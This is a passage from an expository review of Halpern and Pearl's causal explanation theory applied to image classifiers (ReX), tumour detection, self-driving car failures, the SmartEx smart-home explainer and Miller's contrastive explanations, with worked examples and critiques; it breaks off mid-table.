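| EX1(a): the explanation contains part of a cause | Does not test it |
| EX1(b): the explanation is sufficient throughout K | Tests it in one image, with everything else covered |
| EX2: the explanation is minimal | Approximates it |
| EX3: the explanation and the label can occur together | Satisfied by the original image |
| EX4: the explanation is nontrivial | Does not require it |

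Skipping EX1(a) is partly justified. Chockler and Halpern prove that the condition follows from the others if the pixels are independent, some image gets a different label, and the explanation is sufficient in every possible setting. But ReX tests sufficiency in only one setting. Suppose a network gives the label "cat" to a photograph of a cat and a dog. It might also give that label to the cat's ears alone, but give the label "dog" to the ears and the dog's face together. The ears would then pass ReX's test but would not be sufficient in every partial covering.

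To find the pixels, ReX divides the image at random into four pieces and tests which combinations of pieces keep the label. It scores each piece by its responsibility, which is 1 divided by the number of pieces in the smallest combination that includes it and keeps the label. A piece that keeps the label by itself scores 1, and two pieces that are needed together score 1/2 each. ReX then subdivides the high-scoring pieces and repeats the process from other random divisions. Finally, it ranks the pixels by their average score and uncovers them in that order until the label returns. The number of calls to the network grows in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas testing every subset of 10,000 pixels would take 2^10,000 calls.

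The resulting explanations cover 3% to 5% of the image on average, less than those from the other black-box tools that Chockler and colleagues tested. In a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person, the rear tyre alone was enough for the label "bus", while the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one.

The method assumes that pixels do not affect one another. Chockler and Halpern adopt this assumption for simplicity but consider it false in general, because pixels that show a cat's ear should have pixels that show an eye below them. Chockler and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that a person who steps in front of a bus hides part of it without changing the rest of the picture. They therefore regard the ear and eye as correlated rather than causally related. Their defense seems right for explaining how the network responds to an array of numbers, but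 the assumption would be wrong for a screen on which lighting one pixel switches off another, which has the same structure as the example of Suzy's and Billy's rocks.

A more serious problem is that a mostly black picture looks like nothing the network learned from. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) says this is true of virtually every covered image that ReX creates. The network's response to such images may reveal little about how it treats ordinary ones. *3D ReX* (2025) acknowledges that what counts as a meaningful covering is debatable and often depends on the data, the task and the network. It also cites evidence for using black. On brain scans with tumours, ReX's explanations coincided well with the regions people had marked.

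### No tumour

The label "no tumour" is harder to explain because there is no object to uncover. *What is Missing?* (2026) shows this with a small network that separates images with a green pixel from images without one. Two standard methods correctly identify the green pixel as the reason for the first label. For the second label, they highlight some of the other pixels without indicating that green matters.

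Under the 2016 definition with all images in K, the explanation of "no green pixel" is that every pixel is some other colour, because any pixel left out might be green. The explanation can be shorter if the missing object has a minimum size. Suppose a strip of eight pixels shows a tumour if at least three neighbouring pixels are bright. If the third and sixth pixels are dark, no three neighbours can all be bright, so these two values explain "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern suggest covering a scan with a "net" of such pixels, with gaps too small for the smallest tumour. They point out that a net would not work for cats, which have no distinctive colour.

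Without such knowledge, one can look for a partial explanation and score it by α, the chance that it contains part of a cause, and β, the chance that imposing it produces the label. But because tumours are rare, poor explanations score well. One dark pixel is hardly a reason to believe that a patient is healthy. Yet if only one scan in 100 shows a tumour, imposing almost any single pixel value leaves about 99% of scans labelled "no tumour", so β is about 0.99. α can also be high, since changing that pixel along with enough others usually changes the label to "tumour".

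Chockler and Halpern would keep the definition but take the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour. They would also require α and β to be very close to 1. If 40 in 100 of these patients had a tumour, the single pixel's β would fall to about 0.6. An acceptable explanation would then have to rule out a tumour at all the most likely sites. The definition therefore gives a sensible answer only if someone has first decided which images are likely.

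They also describe how a radiologist might justify "no tumour" to another expert by pointing to the most suspicious regions and saying why they are harmless. To imitate this, one can lower β so that the explanation covers fewer regions, or restrict K to images in which all other regions are blank. Restricting K seems the better choice, because lowering β conflicts with the earlier demand that β be close to 1.

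Chockler and Halpern left the implementation for later. ReX's ranking helps little with a healthy scan, because a tumour could be anywhere and all pixels matter equally. The program in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes a scan labelled healthy and finds the most similar scan labelled as diseased. It then moves a small patch of the healthy scan, step by step, towards the pixel values that ReX identified as the explanation of the disease label, until the healthy scan's label changes. If that fails, it tries a larger patch.

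The best version changed the label of 85% of 560 brain scans while staying within 0.25 of the original on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference. It also changed the label of 67% of 277 skin lesion images, within a looser limit of 0.48. Two methods that use a second neural network to generate the new image did worse at small distances. They did better on the skin images at larger distances, but only by altering the picture substantially.

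Changing the image this way tests whether the label depends on the patch, much as AC2 does, but it does not identify anything sufficient for "no tumour". Kelly and colleagues thus keep the causal half of the definition and drop the sufficiency half, which ReX keeps. They also warn that the altered patch need not look like a real tumour, because it is meant to show what the classifier responds to.

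### How hard it is to find an explanation

The approximations are hard to avoid. In *Complexity Results for Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2002) work out how difficult it is to recognise and to find Halpern and Pearl's explanations, using the original 2001 definition of cause.

Their results place each problem in a class. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof of "yes", although finding the proof may require a very large search. Higher classes nest one search inside another. A question in Σ₂ᴾ has the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?", and Σ₃ᴾ adds another round. Πₖᴾ contains the same questions as Σₖᴾ with "yes" and "no" exchanged. A question in D₂ᴾ combines one from Σ₂ᴾ with one from Π₂ᴾ, and Dᴾ is the same combination one level lower. Each problem below is complete for its class, meaning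 it is as hard as any other problem in that class.

| Question | Any model | Model with only two-valued variables |
|---|---|---|
| Is this conjunction an explanation, given a list of the settings in K? | D₂ᴾ | Dᴾ |
| Can we build an explanation from these variables? | Σ₃ᴾ | Σ₂ᴾ |
| Is this conjunction an explanation, given only a rule for membership in K? | Π₄ᴾ | Π₃ᴾ |

To recognise an explanation, a program must check that the conjunction is a cause in the relevant settings (EX2) and that every smaller conjunction fails that test (EX3). To find an explanation, it must also search through the candidates. Eiter and Lukasiewicz call this search problem "triple NP-hard", because it would remain NP-hard even if the program could solve any Σ₂ᴾ problem in a single step.

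The last row matters most for images. If K contains every partial covering of a picture with 10,000 pixels, it has 2^10,000 members, so a program can only be given a rule for generating them. ReX avoids this problem by testing sufficiency in a single covered image, but Chockler and colleagues prove that finding even this simpler kind of explanation exactly is intractable.

The difficulty of recognising a cause also depends on the definition used. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* shows that the problem is D₂ᴾ-complete under the 2005 definition, but Halpern proved that it is only Dᴾ-complete under his 2015 modification.

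Some models are easy. Eiter and Lukasiewicz show that a program can recognise causes and explanations in polynomial time if each variable has a limited number of values and the causal graph has one of these shapes:

- **A tree** in which a single proposed cause leads to a single effect and each variable depends directly on only a few others.
- **A layered graph** in which each variable directly affects only variables in the next layer, and no layer is wide.
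- **A decomposable graph**, which one can split into a chain of small parts, provided that the program is given the split.

An image classifier has the simplest possible layered graph, with the pixels in one layer and the label in the next. But the width of the pixel layer is the number of pixels in the image, so the result does not help.

### A car that hits an obstacle

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) extends ReX's definition from images to computer-controlled machines, such as self-driving cars. In its example, a neural network steers a simulated car along a track with round obstacles. When the car crashes, the explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that would produce the same crash if all the others were removed. The empty track plays the same role as the black image in ReX.

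This requires three changes to the theory, one of which concerns the track. A program can remove an obstacle but not the track's width or curve, and the position of the obstacles depends on both. Elimelech and colleagues therefore treat the track's shape as an outside variable and keep it constant. The shape is an unstated part of every explanation.

Another change accounts for time. A classifier receives the whole image at once, but a car may crash before its sensors reach the obstacles at the end of the track. An explanation may include only obstacles that the car observed. The unobserved obstacles stay in the model because the car may head towards them if an early obstacle is removed, and they can then rule out a candidate explanation.

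The remaining change is to the explanandum. If it is "the car crashed", removing an obstacle may lead to a different crash that the program would count as the same outcome. If it is the car's exact path, the slightest deviation counts as a different outcome and nothing can be left out. Elimelech and colleagues ask the user to define which crashes count as the same. In their experiments, two crashes are the same if the car hits the same obstacle.

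Their first algorithm simulates every subset of the observed obstacles and returns the smallest one that reproduces the crash. The second begins with a fixed number of random removals, from which it estimates each obstacle's responsibility. It then adds obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash recurs, and can finish by searching for a smaller explanation within that set. Elimelech and colleagues tested both on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. These are the medians when the second algorithm starts with 200 random removals:

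| Obstacles on the track | Size of explanation: exhaustive | Guided | Guided and minimised | Simulations: exhaustive | Guided | Guided and minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 64 | 205 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 192 | 206 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1,024 | 207 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 7.5 | 3 | 1,152 | 207 | 399 |

Two or three obstacles were typically enough to reproduce a crash. The guided search found explanations of the same size with its final minimising step and more than twice that size without it. It saved work only on the crowded tracks, since simulating every subset took less work with six or nine obstacles. The number of random removals also mattered. With only 100, the minimised search needed 1,261 simulations for 15 obstacles, more than the exhaustive search.

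Like ReX, these algorithms look only for what is sufficient. Elimelech and colleagues suggest that a minimal set of obstacles whose removal prevents the crash might explain a failure better and leave this for future work.

### The person looking at the picture

In these tools, K is a set of test images or test tracks, not what the person asking considers possible. Someone who asks why a network labelled a photograph "cat" can usually see the photograph, so their own K would contain only that image. They would learn nothing new from being told a pixel's value, so no answer would satisfy the 2005 version of EX4.

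The person does not know how the network works, much as Mr Johansson's friend knew about the job but not about the danger of asbestos. The person learns from ReX's answer that these pixels are enough for the label, which is a fact about the equation for O. In the general definition of 2005, this fact would belong in ψ, the part of an explanation that describes how the world works. That definition needs a K made of pairs of model and setting, which makes recognising an explanation computationally harder. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2003) find, in the journal version of their complexity results, that the task becomes Π₃ᴾ-complete, even if all variables have only two values.

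The probabilities are no longer personal either. In the example of Victoria's tan, they were her friend's, but Chockler and Halpern take them to be the chances of seeing various images, which the network presumably learns in training. A radiologist and a patient who ask about the same scan get the same pixels if the network and the covering colour are the same.

Users can still make some choices. A clinician could tell Kelly and colleagues' program which part of the scan to alter, and a car's owner can decide which crashes count as the same. These choices specify the question, but they don't tell the program what the user already knows, which K was meant to represent.

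Chockler and Halpern's two radiologists are a better counterexample. If both experts already regard most of the brain as unsuspicious, a K restricted to the remaining regions describes what the listener considers possible, and a listener with different suspicions would need a different K. So the definition can still be fitted to the individual, but ReX and the car algorithms do not use it that way. Their evaluations do not involve an explainee either. Chockler and colleagues measure the size of explanations and how quickly the network's confidence rises as pixels are uncovered, while Elimelech and colleagues count obstacles and simulations. Kelly and colleagues plan to find out whether clinicians consider the altered scans useful.

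## A muted television explained to three people

ReX returns the same pixels for a picture no matter who asks. Sadeghi and colleagues designed SmartEx for cases where several people ask about the same event and each needs a different answer. In their main example, Bob has set up a rule that mutes the television in an office kitchen if it is on during a meeting in a nearby room.

Alice, Bob's colleague, tries to play music over lunch, but the television goes silent, and it does so again each time she unmutes it. Bob sees her struggling, but he does not know there is a meeting in room 1 and does not connect the silence with his rule. On another occasion Dana, a visitor, is waiting alone in the kitchen for her host when the sound stops, although she has not touched anything. All three want to know why the television went silent.

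### The objection to a list of events

Sadeghi and colleagues object that a bare conjunction of events ignores the user. This is part of their wider complaint about what they call algorithmic explanations, which describe how a system works and are the same for everyone. People also use explanations to learn, to persuade or to decide who is to blame. Alice may care less about how the television works than about whom to ask to change the rule.

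The objection leaves out K, which Halpern and Pearl call the "epistemic state". But Sadeghi and colleagues use the same term to justify Bob's answer. They argue that Bob knows his rule, so he needs to hear only about the meeting and the television. We can see what SmartEx adds by looking at how it arrives at the three answers.

### Constructs, views and an inference function

The building blocks of an explanation in SmartEx are "explanation constructs": facts, events, rules and specifications that concern the system or the world around it. Algorithmic constructs describe the mechanism behind something a machine did. Contextual constructs give related information, such as who set up a rule. Four definitions use these constructs:

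- **Definition 1.** An explanation Ψ of the explanandum φ is a conjunction of constructs, each algorithmic or contextual.
- **Definition 2.** A view is a selection of constructs from Ψ. The most detailed view is Ψ itself.
- **Definition 3.** An inference function takes the explanandum and the relevant contextual factors and picks the most suitable view for a particular explainee.
- **Definition 4.** A transformation function turns the chosen view into ordinary language.

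For the silent television, Ψ has six constructs. Sadeghi and colleagues first work out by hand which of them each person should hear:

| Construct | Type | Bob | Alice | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a meeting in room 1 | Algorithmic | Yes | Yes | No |
| The television is on | Algorithmic | Yes | Yes | No |
| The rule fired | Algorithmic | No | No | Yes |
| The television is mute | Algorithmic | No | No | Yes |
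| Bob set the rule | Contextual | No | No | Yes |
| What the rule says | Contextual | No | Yes | No |

Definition 1 keeps the form of Halpern and Pearl's explanation but none of their four conditions. Taken literally, it would let a true account of why the lobby lights came on explain the silent television, because the constructs need not relate to the explanandum. They also need not be new to the explainee or free of unnecessary detail. Definition 3, similarly, does not say what makes a view suitable. The definitions therefore leave most of the task to two algorithms, one that finds the cause and one that picks the view.

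"Context" also has two uses here. Some contextual facts, such as Bob having set the rule, go into the explanation and could be ordinary events in a structural model. Others, such as Alice being on a break, only help to choose a view. Only this second kind goes beyond the original account, and even some of these facts are substitutes for K.

### Matching rules to the log

SmartEx works with systems that follow "if precondition, then action" rules. Algorithm 1 takes the action to be explained, the list of rules, and a log of events that goes back a chosen number of minutes. It then proceeds as follows:

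1. It collects the rules that have the explanandum among their actions.
2. Among these, it looks for a rule whose actions all appear in the log at the same time as the explanandum, and whose preconditions all appear there earlier.
3. It checks that the preconditions, with their "and"s and "or"s, come out true as a whole.
4. It returns the rule together with its preconditions and actions, or nothing if no rule fits.

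Suppose the television has been on since 12:10, a meeting starts in room 1 at 12:30, and the television mutes a second later. Bob's rule is the only one that mutes the television. The log contains the rule's one action at the right time and its preconditions earlier, so the algorithm returns the rule. This result is the same for Bob, Alice and Dana.

As printed, step 2 is too strict for rules that contain "or". Bob's rule covers meetings in rooms 1, 2 or 3. If each room counts as a separate precondition, the algorithm would accept the rule only if the log contained meetings in all three. Step 3 would handle the "or" correctly, but step 2 would reject the rule first. Sadeghi and colleagues presumably intended step 2 to cover only the preconditions that the rule needed on this occasion. The prototype avoids the problem because its rule mentions only "a meeting".

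### Choosing a view

The inference function chooses between four views:

- **Full** gives the rule, who set it up, and the events that triggered it.
- **Fact** gives only the events that triggered the rule.
- **Rule** gives only the rule.
- **Simplified** mentions that a rule set up by a certain person was responsible, but not what the rule is.

This order, from Full to Simplified, is also their order of "expressiveness". Four contextual factors determine the choice, in order of priority: the user's state, how often the user has faced the same explanandum, the user's technical level, and the user's role. Sadeghi and colleagues give a table of the views that suit each value. For the first two factors, it reads:

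| View | In a meeting | On a break | Working | First time | Second time | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fact | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Simplified | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The table is based on the idea that busy people want a short explanation and that someone who meets a puzzling event for the first time needs a full one. "More often" means more than twice in the last three months. For the other two factors, non-technical users and guests get the simplest view.

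Algorithm 2 starts with all four views and applies the factors in order. At each step, it keeps only the views that suit the user's value for that factor. If this would leave no views, it skips the factor. It then returns the most expressive view that remains after the last factor.

In the reported test, all three people are on a break, are technical users and are asking for the first time. They differ only in role. These are the answers, slightly shortened:

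| Explainee | Role | View | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Owner | Fact | There is a meeting in room 1 and the TV is playing. |
| Alice | Co-worker | Full | Bob set up a rule that mutes the TV if it is playing during a meeting. There is a meeting in room 1 and the TV is playing, so the rule fired. |
| Dana | Guest | Simplified | Bob set up a rule, and it has just fired. |

Bob and Dana get the constructs planned for them, except that Dana's sentence no longer mentions the television. Alice gets more than planned, because none of the four views contains only the rule and the events that triggered it.

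### Dana's answer does not follow from the algorithm

We can run Algorithm 2 by hand to see whether it produces these answers. For all three people, it starts like this:

1. They are on a break, which suits all four views, so none drops out.
2. They are asking for the first time, which leaves Full and Fact.
3. They are technical users. This step must leave both views in place, because Alice ends up with Full and Bob with Fact, and the algorithm never restores a view that it has removed.

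That leaves only the role to consider. Bob is the owner, which rules out Full and leaves Fact. Alice is a co-worker, so Full stays available, and she gets it because it is the most expressive view. Both results match the printed answers.

Dana's does not, because Simplified dropped out at step 2 and no policy for guests can bring it back. If guests may have only the Simplified view, their policy allows neither of the remaining views, Full and Fact, so the algorithm skips the policy and returns Full. Bob wanted to hide the details from the visitor, who would instead hear about the rule, the meeting and the room, just like Alice.

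If Dana asked again on a later visit, she would get Fact, which still mentions the meeting. She would get Simplified only from the third time on, after the system had told her everything it was supposed to keep from her.

As printed, the table and the algorithm cannot produce the answer reported for Dana. Sadeghi and colleagues call the table a simplified representation of the prototype's policies, so the prototype may contain something the table omits.

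The cause of the problem is the order of the factors. Role is the only one of the four that protects privacy, and it comes last. For many users, the choice is over before the algorithm reaches it:

| | First time | Second time | More often |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a meeting | Rule or Simplified | Rule | Simplified |
| On a break | Full or Fact | Fact or Rule | Simplified |
| Working | Fact | Fact or Rule | Simplified |

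The first two factors leave these views. In five of the nine cases they leave only one, so technical level and role make no difference. For example, a guest who is working and asks for the first time always gets Fact.

Applying role first would fix the example. If guests may have only Simplified, Dana has only that view left after the first step. The algorithm would then skip "first time", because that factor would remove her last view. Bob would still get Fact and Alice would still get Full. The rule that no factor may remove the last view makes sense for length and detail, where some answer is better than none. But a privacy restriction should not be overridden because a user is new to the problem.

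Under the same table, Alice would get Fact if she were working instead of on a break, so she would hear about the meeting but not about the rule. That answer suits Bob, who knows the rule, but Alice would have to guess why a meeting in another room should silence the television. SmartEx would shorten the answer because she was busy, without checking whether she already knew the part it removed.

### The same case with Halpern and Pearl's definition

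To redo the case with the 2005 definition, we need a model and a K for each person. Let Rule be 1 if Bob's rule is in force, Meeting be 1 if there is a meeting nearby, Playing be 1 if the television is playing, and Mute be 1 if it is muted.

If the rule were the only thing that could mute the television, Bob would have nothing to ask. He knows about the rule and can hear the silence, so he could deduce the meeting, as the detective deduced both arsonists when lightning was impossible. Sadeghi and colleagues mention that a direct command or a remote control can also mute the television. So let Remote be 1 if someone mutes it that way:

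- Mute = max(min(Rule, Meeting, Playing), Remote)

We represent the rule here as a variable rather than as part of the equations. The danger of asbestos was a general causal law, but Bob's rule is an entry he made in a computer and can delete. We can therefore treat it as an event, and we don't need the general definition, in which K contains different models.

Everyone knows that the television was playing, so Playing = 1 in every setting. We can write the rest of a setting as three digits, for Rule, Meeting and Remote. Bob knows the rule but not whether there is a meeting, and Alice knows neither.

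| Setting | In Bob's K? | In Alice's K? | "There is a meeting" | "There is a rule" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | Yes | Yes | Cause | Cause | Sufficient cause |
| (1,1,1) | Yes | Yes | Cause | Cause | Sufficient cause |
| (1,0,1) | Yes | Yes | False | True, but not a cause | False |
| (0,1,1) | No | Yes | True, but not a cause | False | False |
| (0,0,1) | No | Yes | False | False | False |

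When Playing is 1, this example has the same structure as the two-match fire. The rule and the meeting correspond to the two matches, and the remote corresponds to the lightning. Alice is like the detective who knows only that the forest burned, and Bob is like the detective after one arsonist has confessed.

For Bob, "there is a meeting" is true in two settings and is a cause in both, so it satisfies EX2. It satisfies EX4 because it is false in (1,0,1). The meeting satisfies EX2 without the rule, so the rule cannot be part of his explanation.

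The meeting alone is not an explanation for Alice because of (0,1,1), where there is a meeting but no rule, and someone used the remote. The rule alone is not an explanation because of (1,0,1), where there is a rule but no meeting, and someone used the remote. Together they are a sufficient cause wherever both are true, so her explanation is their conjunction.

"Someone used the remote" also satisfies the four conditions for both of them. Requiring explanations to be true rules it out, because the actual setting is (1,1,0).

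"The television is playing" is in both printed answers but in neither of these explanations. It is true in every setting in K, so adding it to the meeting would violate EX3. Leaving it out helps Alice a little, because she was trying to play music and already knew the television was on. The 2016 version gives the same explanations, because its minimality condition also removes such facts.

Bob's case also shows how role can mislead. Because Bob owns the rule, SmartEx infers that he knows about it. In the story, however, he does not realise that his rule is responsible, and his role as owner does not show why. If he has forgotten the rule, his K is the same as Alice's and he needs her explanation. If he remembers it but has not made the connection, hearing about the meeting may be enough.

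### Why Dana hears less

Dana, like Alice, has noticed the silence and knows about neither the rule nor the meeting. Her K contains the same five settings, so she has the same explanations. If she also knows less than Alice about how smart offices work, her explanation should be longer than Alice's.

The printed answer, that a rule of Bob's fired, is also an explanation. We can express it by adding an inside variable, Fired = min(Rule, Meeting, Playing), and setting Mute = max(Fired, Remote). Fired = 1 is true in (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) and is a cause in both, so it satisfies all four conditions. Like "there was an arsonist", it describes what happened in less detail.

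But "the rule fired" is an explanation for Alice too. An explanation's goodness, probability and explanatory power depend on the model and the explainee's probabilities. If Alice and Dana agree on those, Halpern and Pearl's account provides no basis for giving Alice the long answer and Dana the short one. The answers differ because Bob would rather not reveal the details to Dana, who is a visitor.

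K can still be used to check whether the short answer keeps the meeting secret. In this model the answer does not, because the rule fires only if there is a meeting, so someone who knows the equations can infer the meeting from the firing. The answer hides the meeting from Dana only if she considers it possible that Bob's rule depends on something else, such as the time of day. Alice, once she knows the rule's condition, would learn of the meeting from the same answer. What an answer reveals depends on what the listener already knows, and SmartEx does not represent this. It is also a little odd that a view meant to protect privacy includes Bob's name.

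One could add privacy to the 2005 definition by listing, for each person, the variables that an explanation may mention. Eiter and Lukasiewicz's search problem already takes this form, because the task is to find an explanation built from a given set of variables. With only Fired and Remote on Dana's list, the search would find "the rule fired". If the list contained nothing suitable, the search would fail and the system would have to report that it could not give her an explanation, which seems safer than defaulting to the most detailed view.

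### Which factors K could hold

We can now go through the factors that SmartEx adds:

| Factor | Could K hold it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the rule and what it says | Yes | These are facts about the world that the explainee may or may not know |
| Role: owner | Yes | It stands in for knowing the rule |
| Role: guest | No | It determines what others are willing to reveal |
| Earlier explanations | Mostly | An explanation removes settings from K, but K does not represent boredom or forgetting |
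| Technical level | Partly | K can represent not knowing how the system works, but not difficulty in following an answer |
| User's state | No | Being busy affects how much someone will listen to, not what they know |

Role therefore serves two unrelated purposes. It is used to guess what an owner knows and to limit what a guest may be told. For a manager visiting from another office, or a guest who helped Bob write the rule, what the person knows and what they may be told would have to be specified separately.

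Earlier explanations are the clearest example of a factor that K would handle better. Once Alice has heard about the rule, every setting in her K has Rule = 1. If the television goes silent again next week, she is in Bob's position and needs to hear only about the new meeting. Algorithm 2 only partly matches this result. Its views for a second request are Fact and Rule, so it tells her about the new meeting but also repeats the rule.

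From the third request on, Alice gets only "Bob set up a rule, and it has just fired". This can still help her, because if she remembers the rule, she can infer that there is a meeting. But the system counts her requests and doesn't track what she has learned from the answers. If the earlier answers all gave the Fact view, she has never heard what the rule says.

A user's technical level is harder to represent. A user who has never heard of automation rules is like Mr Johansson's friend, who had never heard that asbestos is dangerous. K can represent such a person if it contains several models. It does not capture a user who knows the facts but cannot follow a long chain of conditions, because Halpern and Pearl's explainee immediately draws every conclusion that follows from what they know.

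So the objection is partly right, but K represents the difference between Bob and Alice more accurately than a role and a count of requests do. However, someone has to supply K. SmartEx can read roles from a user profile and earlier requests from its own records, but nobody has a record of what Alice considers possible.

### What SmartEx gives up

Algorithm 1 searches for a rule that fits the log, without testing what would have happened in the absence of a proposed cause. Sadeghi and colleagues state in a footnote that it assumes there are no duplicate or conflicting rules.

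The shortcut is harmless when the assumption holds and nothing else has muted the television. If only Bob's rule could have muted it, and the rule needed both a meeting and a television that was on, then the television would not have been muted if either had been missing. Using the log therefore gives the same answer as the traditional test for a cause.

Suppose Alice has forgotten that she set a rule to mute the television at 12:30 every day, and a meeting starts at that time. Both rules fit the log, but Algorithm 1 returns only one. Halpern and Pearl's definition would accept either rule as an explanation to someone who knew of neither, as in the either-match fire. SmartEx excludes duplicate rules, and with them the kind of case that required Halpern and Pearl to go beyond the traditional test.

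Remote controls cause a different problem, because the assumption covers only rules. Suppose a meeting starts and someone presses the mute button in the second before the system reacts. If the log records the action the same way whatever its source, every check in Algorithm 1 succeeds, and SmartEx gives Bob's rule as the explanation. But the rule, like Billy's rock, came too late. If someone presses the button when there is no meeting, no rule fits and the algorithm returns nothing, although "someone used the remote" is a good explanation.

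SmartEx also has no counterpart to EX3. If there are meetings in rooms 1 and 2, either alone would trigger the rule, but the Fact view gives the events that satisfy the preconditions without removing unnecessary ones.

SmartEx does run on real devices. The prototype works with Home Assistant, a widely used program for automating homes. A user can ask for an explanation by voice, by scanning a tag or by using a screen, and the system reads the answer aloud and displays it. Sadeghi and colleagues tried the prototype in their laboratory with several scenarios but report only the one with the television. They showed that the system can produce different answers, but they ran no study with users to test whether people like Bob, Alice and Dana would prefer them.

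### A lamp that should have been off

Later work from the same group extends SmartEx. In *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024) describe a plugin that guesses what the user expected to happen instead. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) use this guess to work out what would have had to be different for the expected event to occur. This brings back a counterfactual question, which the original system avoided.

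They also drop the assumption that rules never conflict. Each rule has a priority, and if several are active, only the one with the highest priority fires. To get a device into the state the user expected, one can activate a suitable rule, deactivate the rules that block it, or both. The program first discards any option the user couldn't carry out, such as changing the weather. It then ranks the rest by how few changes they need, how recent the relevant states are, how few side effects they would have, and how unusual the states involved are. The last measure resembles Halpern's ranking of states by normality, which he used to stop the antidote from counting as a cause.

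Trapp and colleagues illustrate the method with a lamp. Alice enters the living room after dark and is surprised to find the lamp on. Four rules apply to it:

| Rule | Priority number | Active now? |
|---|---|---|
| If it is sunny, turn the lamp off | 1 | No |
| If the sun has set, turn the lamp on | 2 | Yes |
| If the room is empty, turn the lamp off | 3 | No |
| If it is after 5 p.m., turn the lamp on | 4 | Yes |

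The program's explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. We can test this by intervening to empty the room and leaving everything else as it was. Three rules are then active. The 5 p.m. rule wins if 4 is the highest priority, and the sunset rule wins if 1 is. The lamp stays on in both cases, so the explanation is false.

The second reading is probably the intended one, because it fits most of the steps that Trapp and colleagues describe. On that reading, the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty and the sun had not set. The filter seems to have removed the second half of that condition because nobody can stop the sun from setting. The resulting advice is practical but wrong, since the lamp will stay on if Alice leaves the room.

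A program could catch this mistake before it answers by applying the chosen changes to its own rules and checking the result. Clause (a) of AC2 requires this kind of test, which is easy to carry out in a smart home because the rules are already written down and the program can run them.

### Letting the user ask again

The group has also built a simulated home to test explanations. In *V-SHiNE* (Sadeghi, Scholz and colleagues, 2026), participants walk through an apartment in a web browser, operate its devices and ask about surprising results. If someone tries to turn off a heater and cannot, the system first explains that the indoor temperature is below 15°C. If the person asks a further question, the system can add that the window is open and that it is also below 15°C outside.

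This avoids part of the guesswork in Algorithm 2. A busy user can stop after one sentence and a curious one can go on, so the system doesn't have to guess from a calendar how much each wants to hear. It also resembles the conversations that Luo and colleagues proposed, in which the listener's feedback reveals what they have not understood. But it would not help with Dana, because the system must still decide which of her further questions to answer.

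*V-SHiNE* lets researchers connect other explanation programs and vary what the system knows about the user, such as whether the person is a novice or an expert. In a later study from the same group, Sadeghi et al. compared fixed and adapted explanations with 159 participants and found that the adapted ones were not always better. *Automatic generation of explanations in autonomous systems*, by Peña-Cáceres, Mestre and colleagues, also fits explanations of a smart home's behaviour to its users' characteristics.

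SmartEx normally gives an explanation only when someone asks. A thesis project in the University of Cologne's *Projects and Theses* tries to detect when an explanation is needed by measuring how far an event departs from what the user expected. Gärdenfors had also tied the need for an explanation to surprise. By that measure, the system might explain the muted television to Alice without being asked, but not to Bob if he remembers his rule and has just watched his colleagues walk into room 1.

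## An animal with seven legs and what the asker expected

People who ask about a surprising event usually expected something else, and a good answer depends on what that was. When a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton reportedly replied, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than nothing at all. The alternative the asker has in mind is called the foil.

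Halpern and Pearl's definition does not include a foil. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, adds one in *Contrastive Explanation*, which he circulated in 2018 and published in 2021.

Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton, who held that the answer to "why P rather than Q?" should cite a difference, meaning a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller does not adopt the view of the philosopher Dennis Temple, who thought that foils needed no special treatment because the question just means "why P and not Q?". If P and Q cannot both happen, "P and not Q" is true exactly when P is, so on his reading Halpern and Pearl's definition would give the same answer whatever the foil.

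### Two kinds of contrast

Miller distinguishes two questions:

- **Why P rather than Q?** Only P happened, and Q is hypothetical. A user might ask why a program labelled a picture "crow" rather than "magpie".
- **Why P but Q?** Both happened, in different cases. A doctor might ask why a program gave this patient one diagnosis but gave a similar patient another.

For the "rather than" question, let φ be the explanandum and ψ the foil. A contrastive cause is a pair (X = x, X = y), which gives the same variables two sets of values. The pair must meet five conditions:

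- **CC1.** X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u), or part of one.
- **CC2.** ψ is false in (M, u).
- **CC3.** There is an intervention after which X = y is a cause of ψ, or part of one.
- **CC4.** Every variable in X has different values in x and y. This is Lipton's difference condition.
- **CC5.** X is maximal: no larger set of variables satisfies CC1 to CC4.

For the "but" question, X = y must be a cause of Q, or part of one, in the other case. That case is also real, so CC3 needs no intervention. The two cases may even have different models, for instance if someone updated the program in between, and the answer can then cite a changed equation.

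A contrastive explanation is a pair of this kind that also suits the explainee's K:

- **CE1.** φ is true and ψ is false in every setting in K.
- **CE2.** The pair is a contrastive cause in every setting in K where X = x.
- **CE3.** X is minimal: no smaller part satisfies CE2.
- **CE4.** The explainee is unsure whether X = x. There must also be an intervention under which the explainee would be unsure whether X = y.

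Miller states CE2 in terms of parts of sufficient causes. This is too broad, because even an irrelevant event, such as a sneeze, can be part of a sufficient cause. We will use actual causes instead.

### Bees, flies and a spider with a missing leg

Miller's main example is a program that sorts small animals by five features:

| Label | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
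| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
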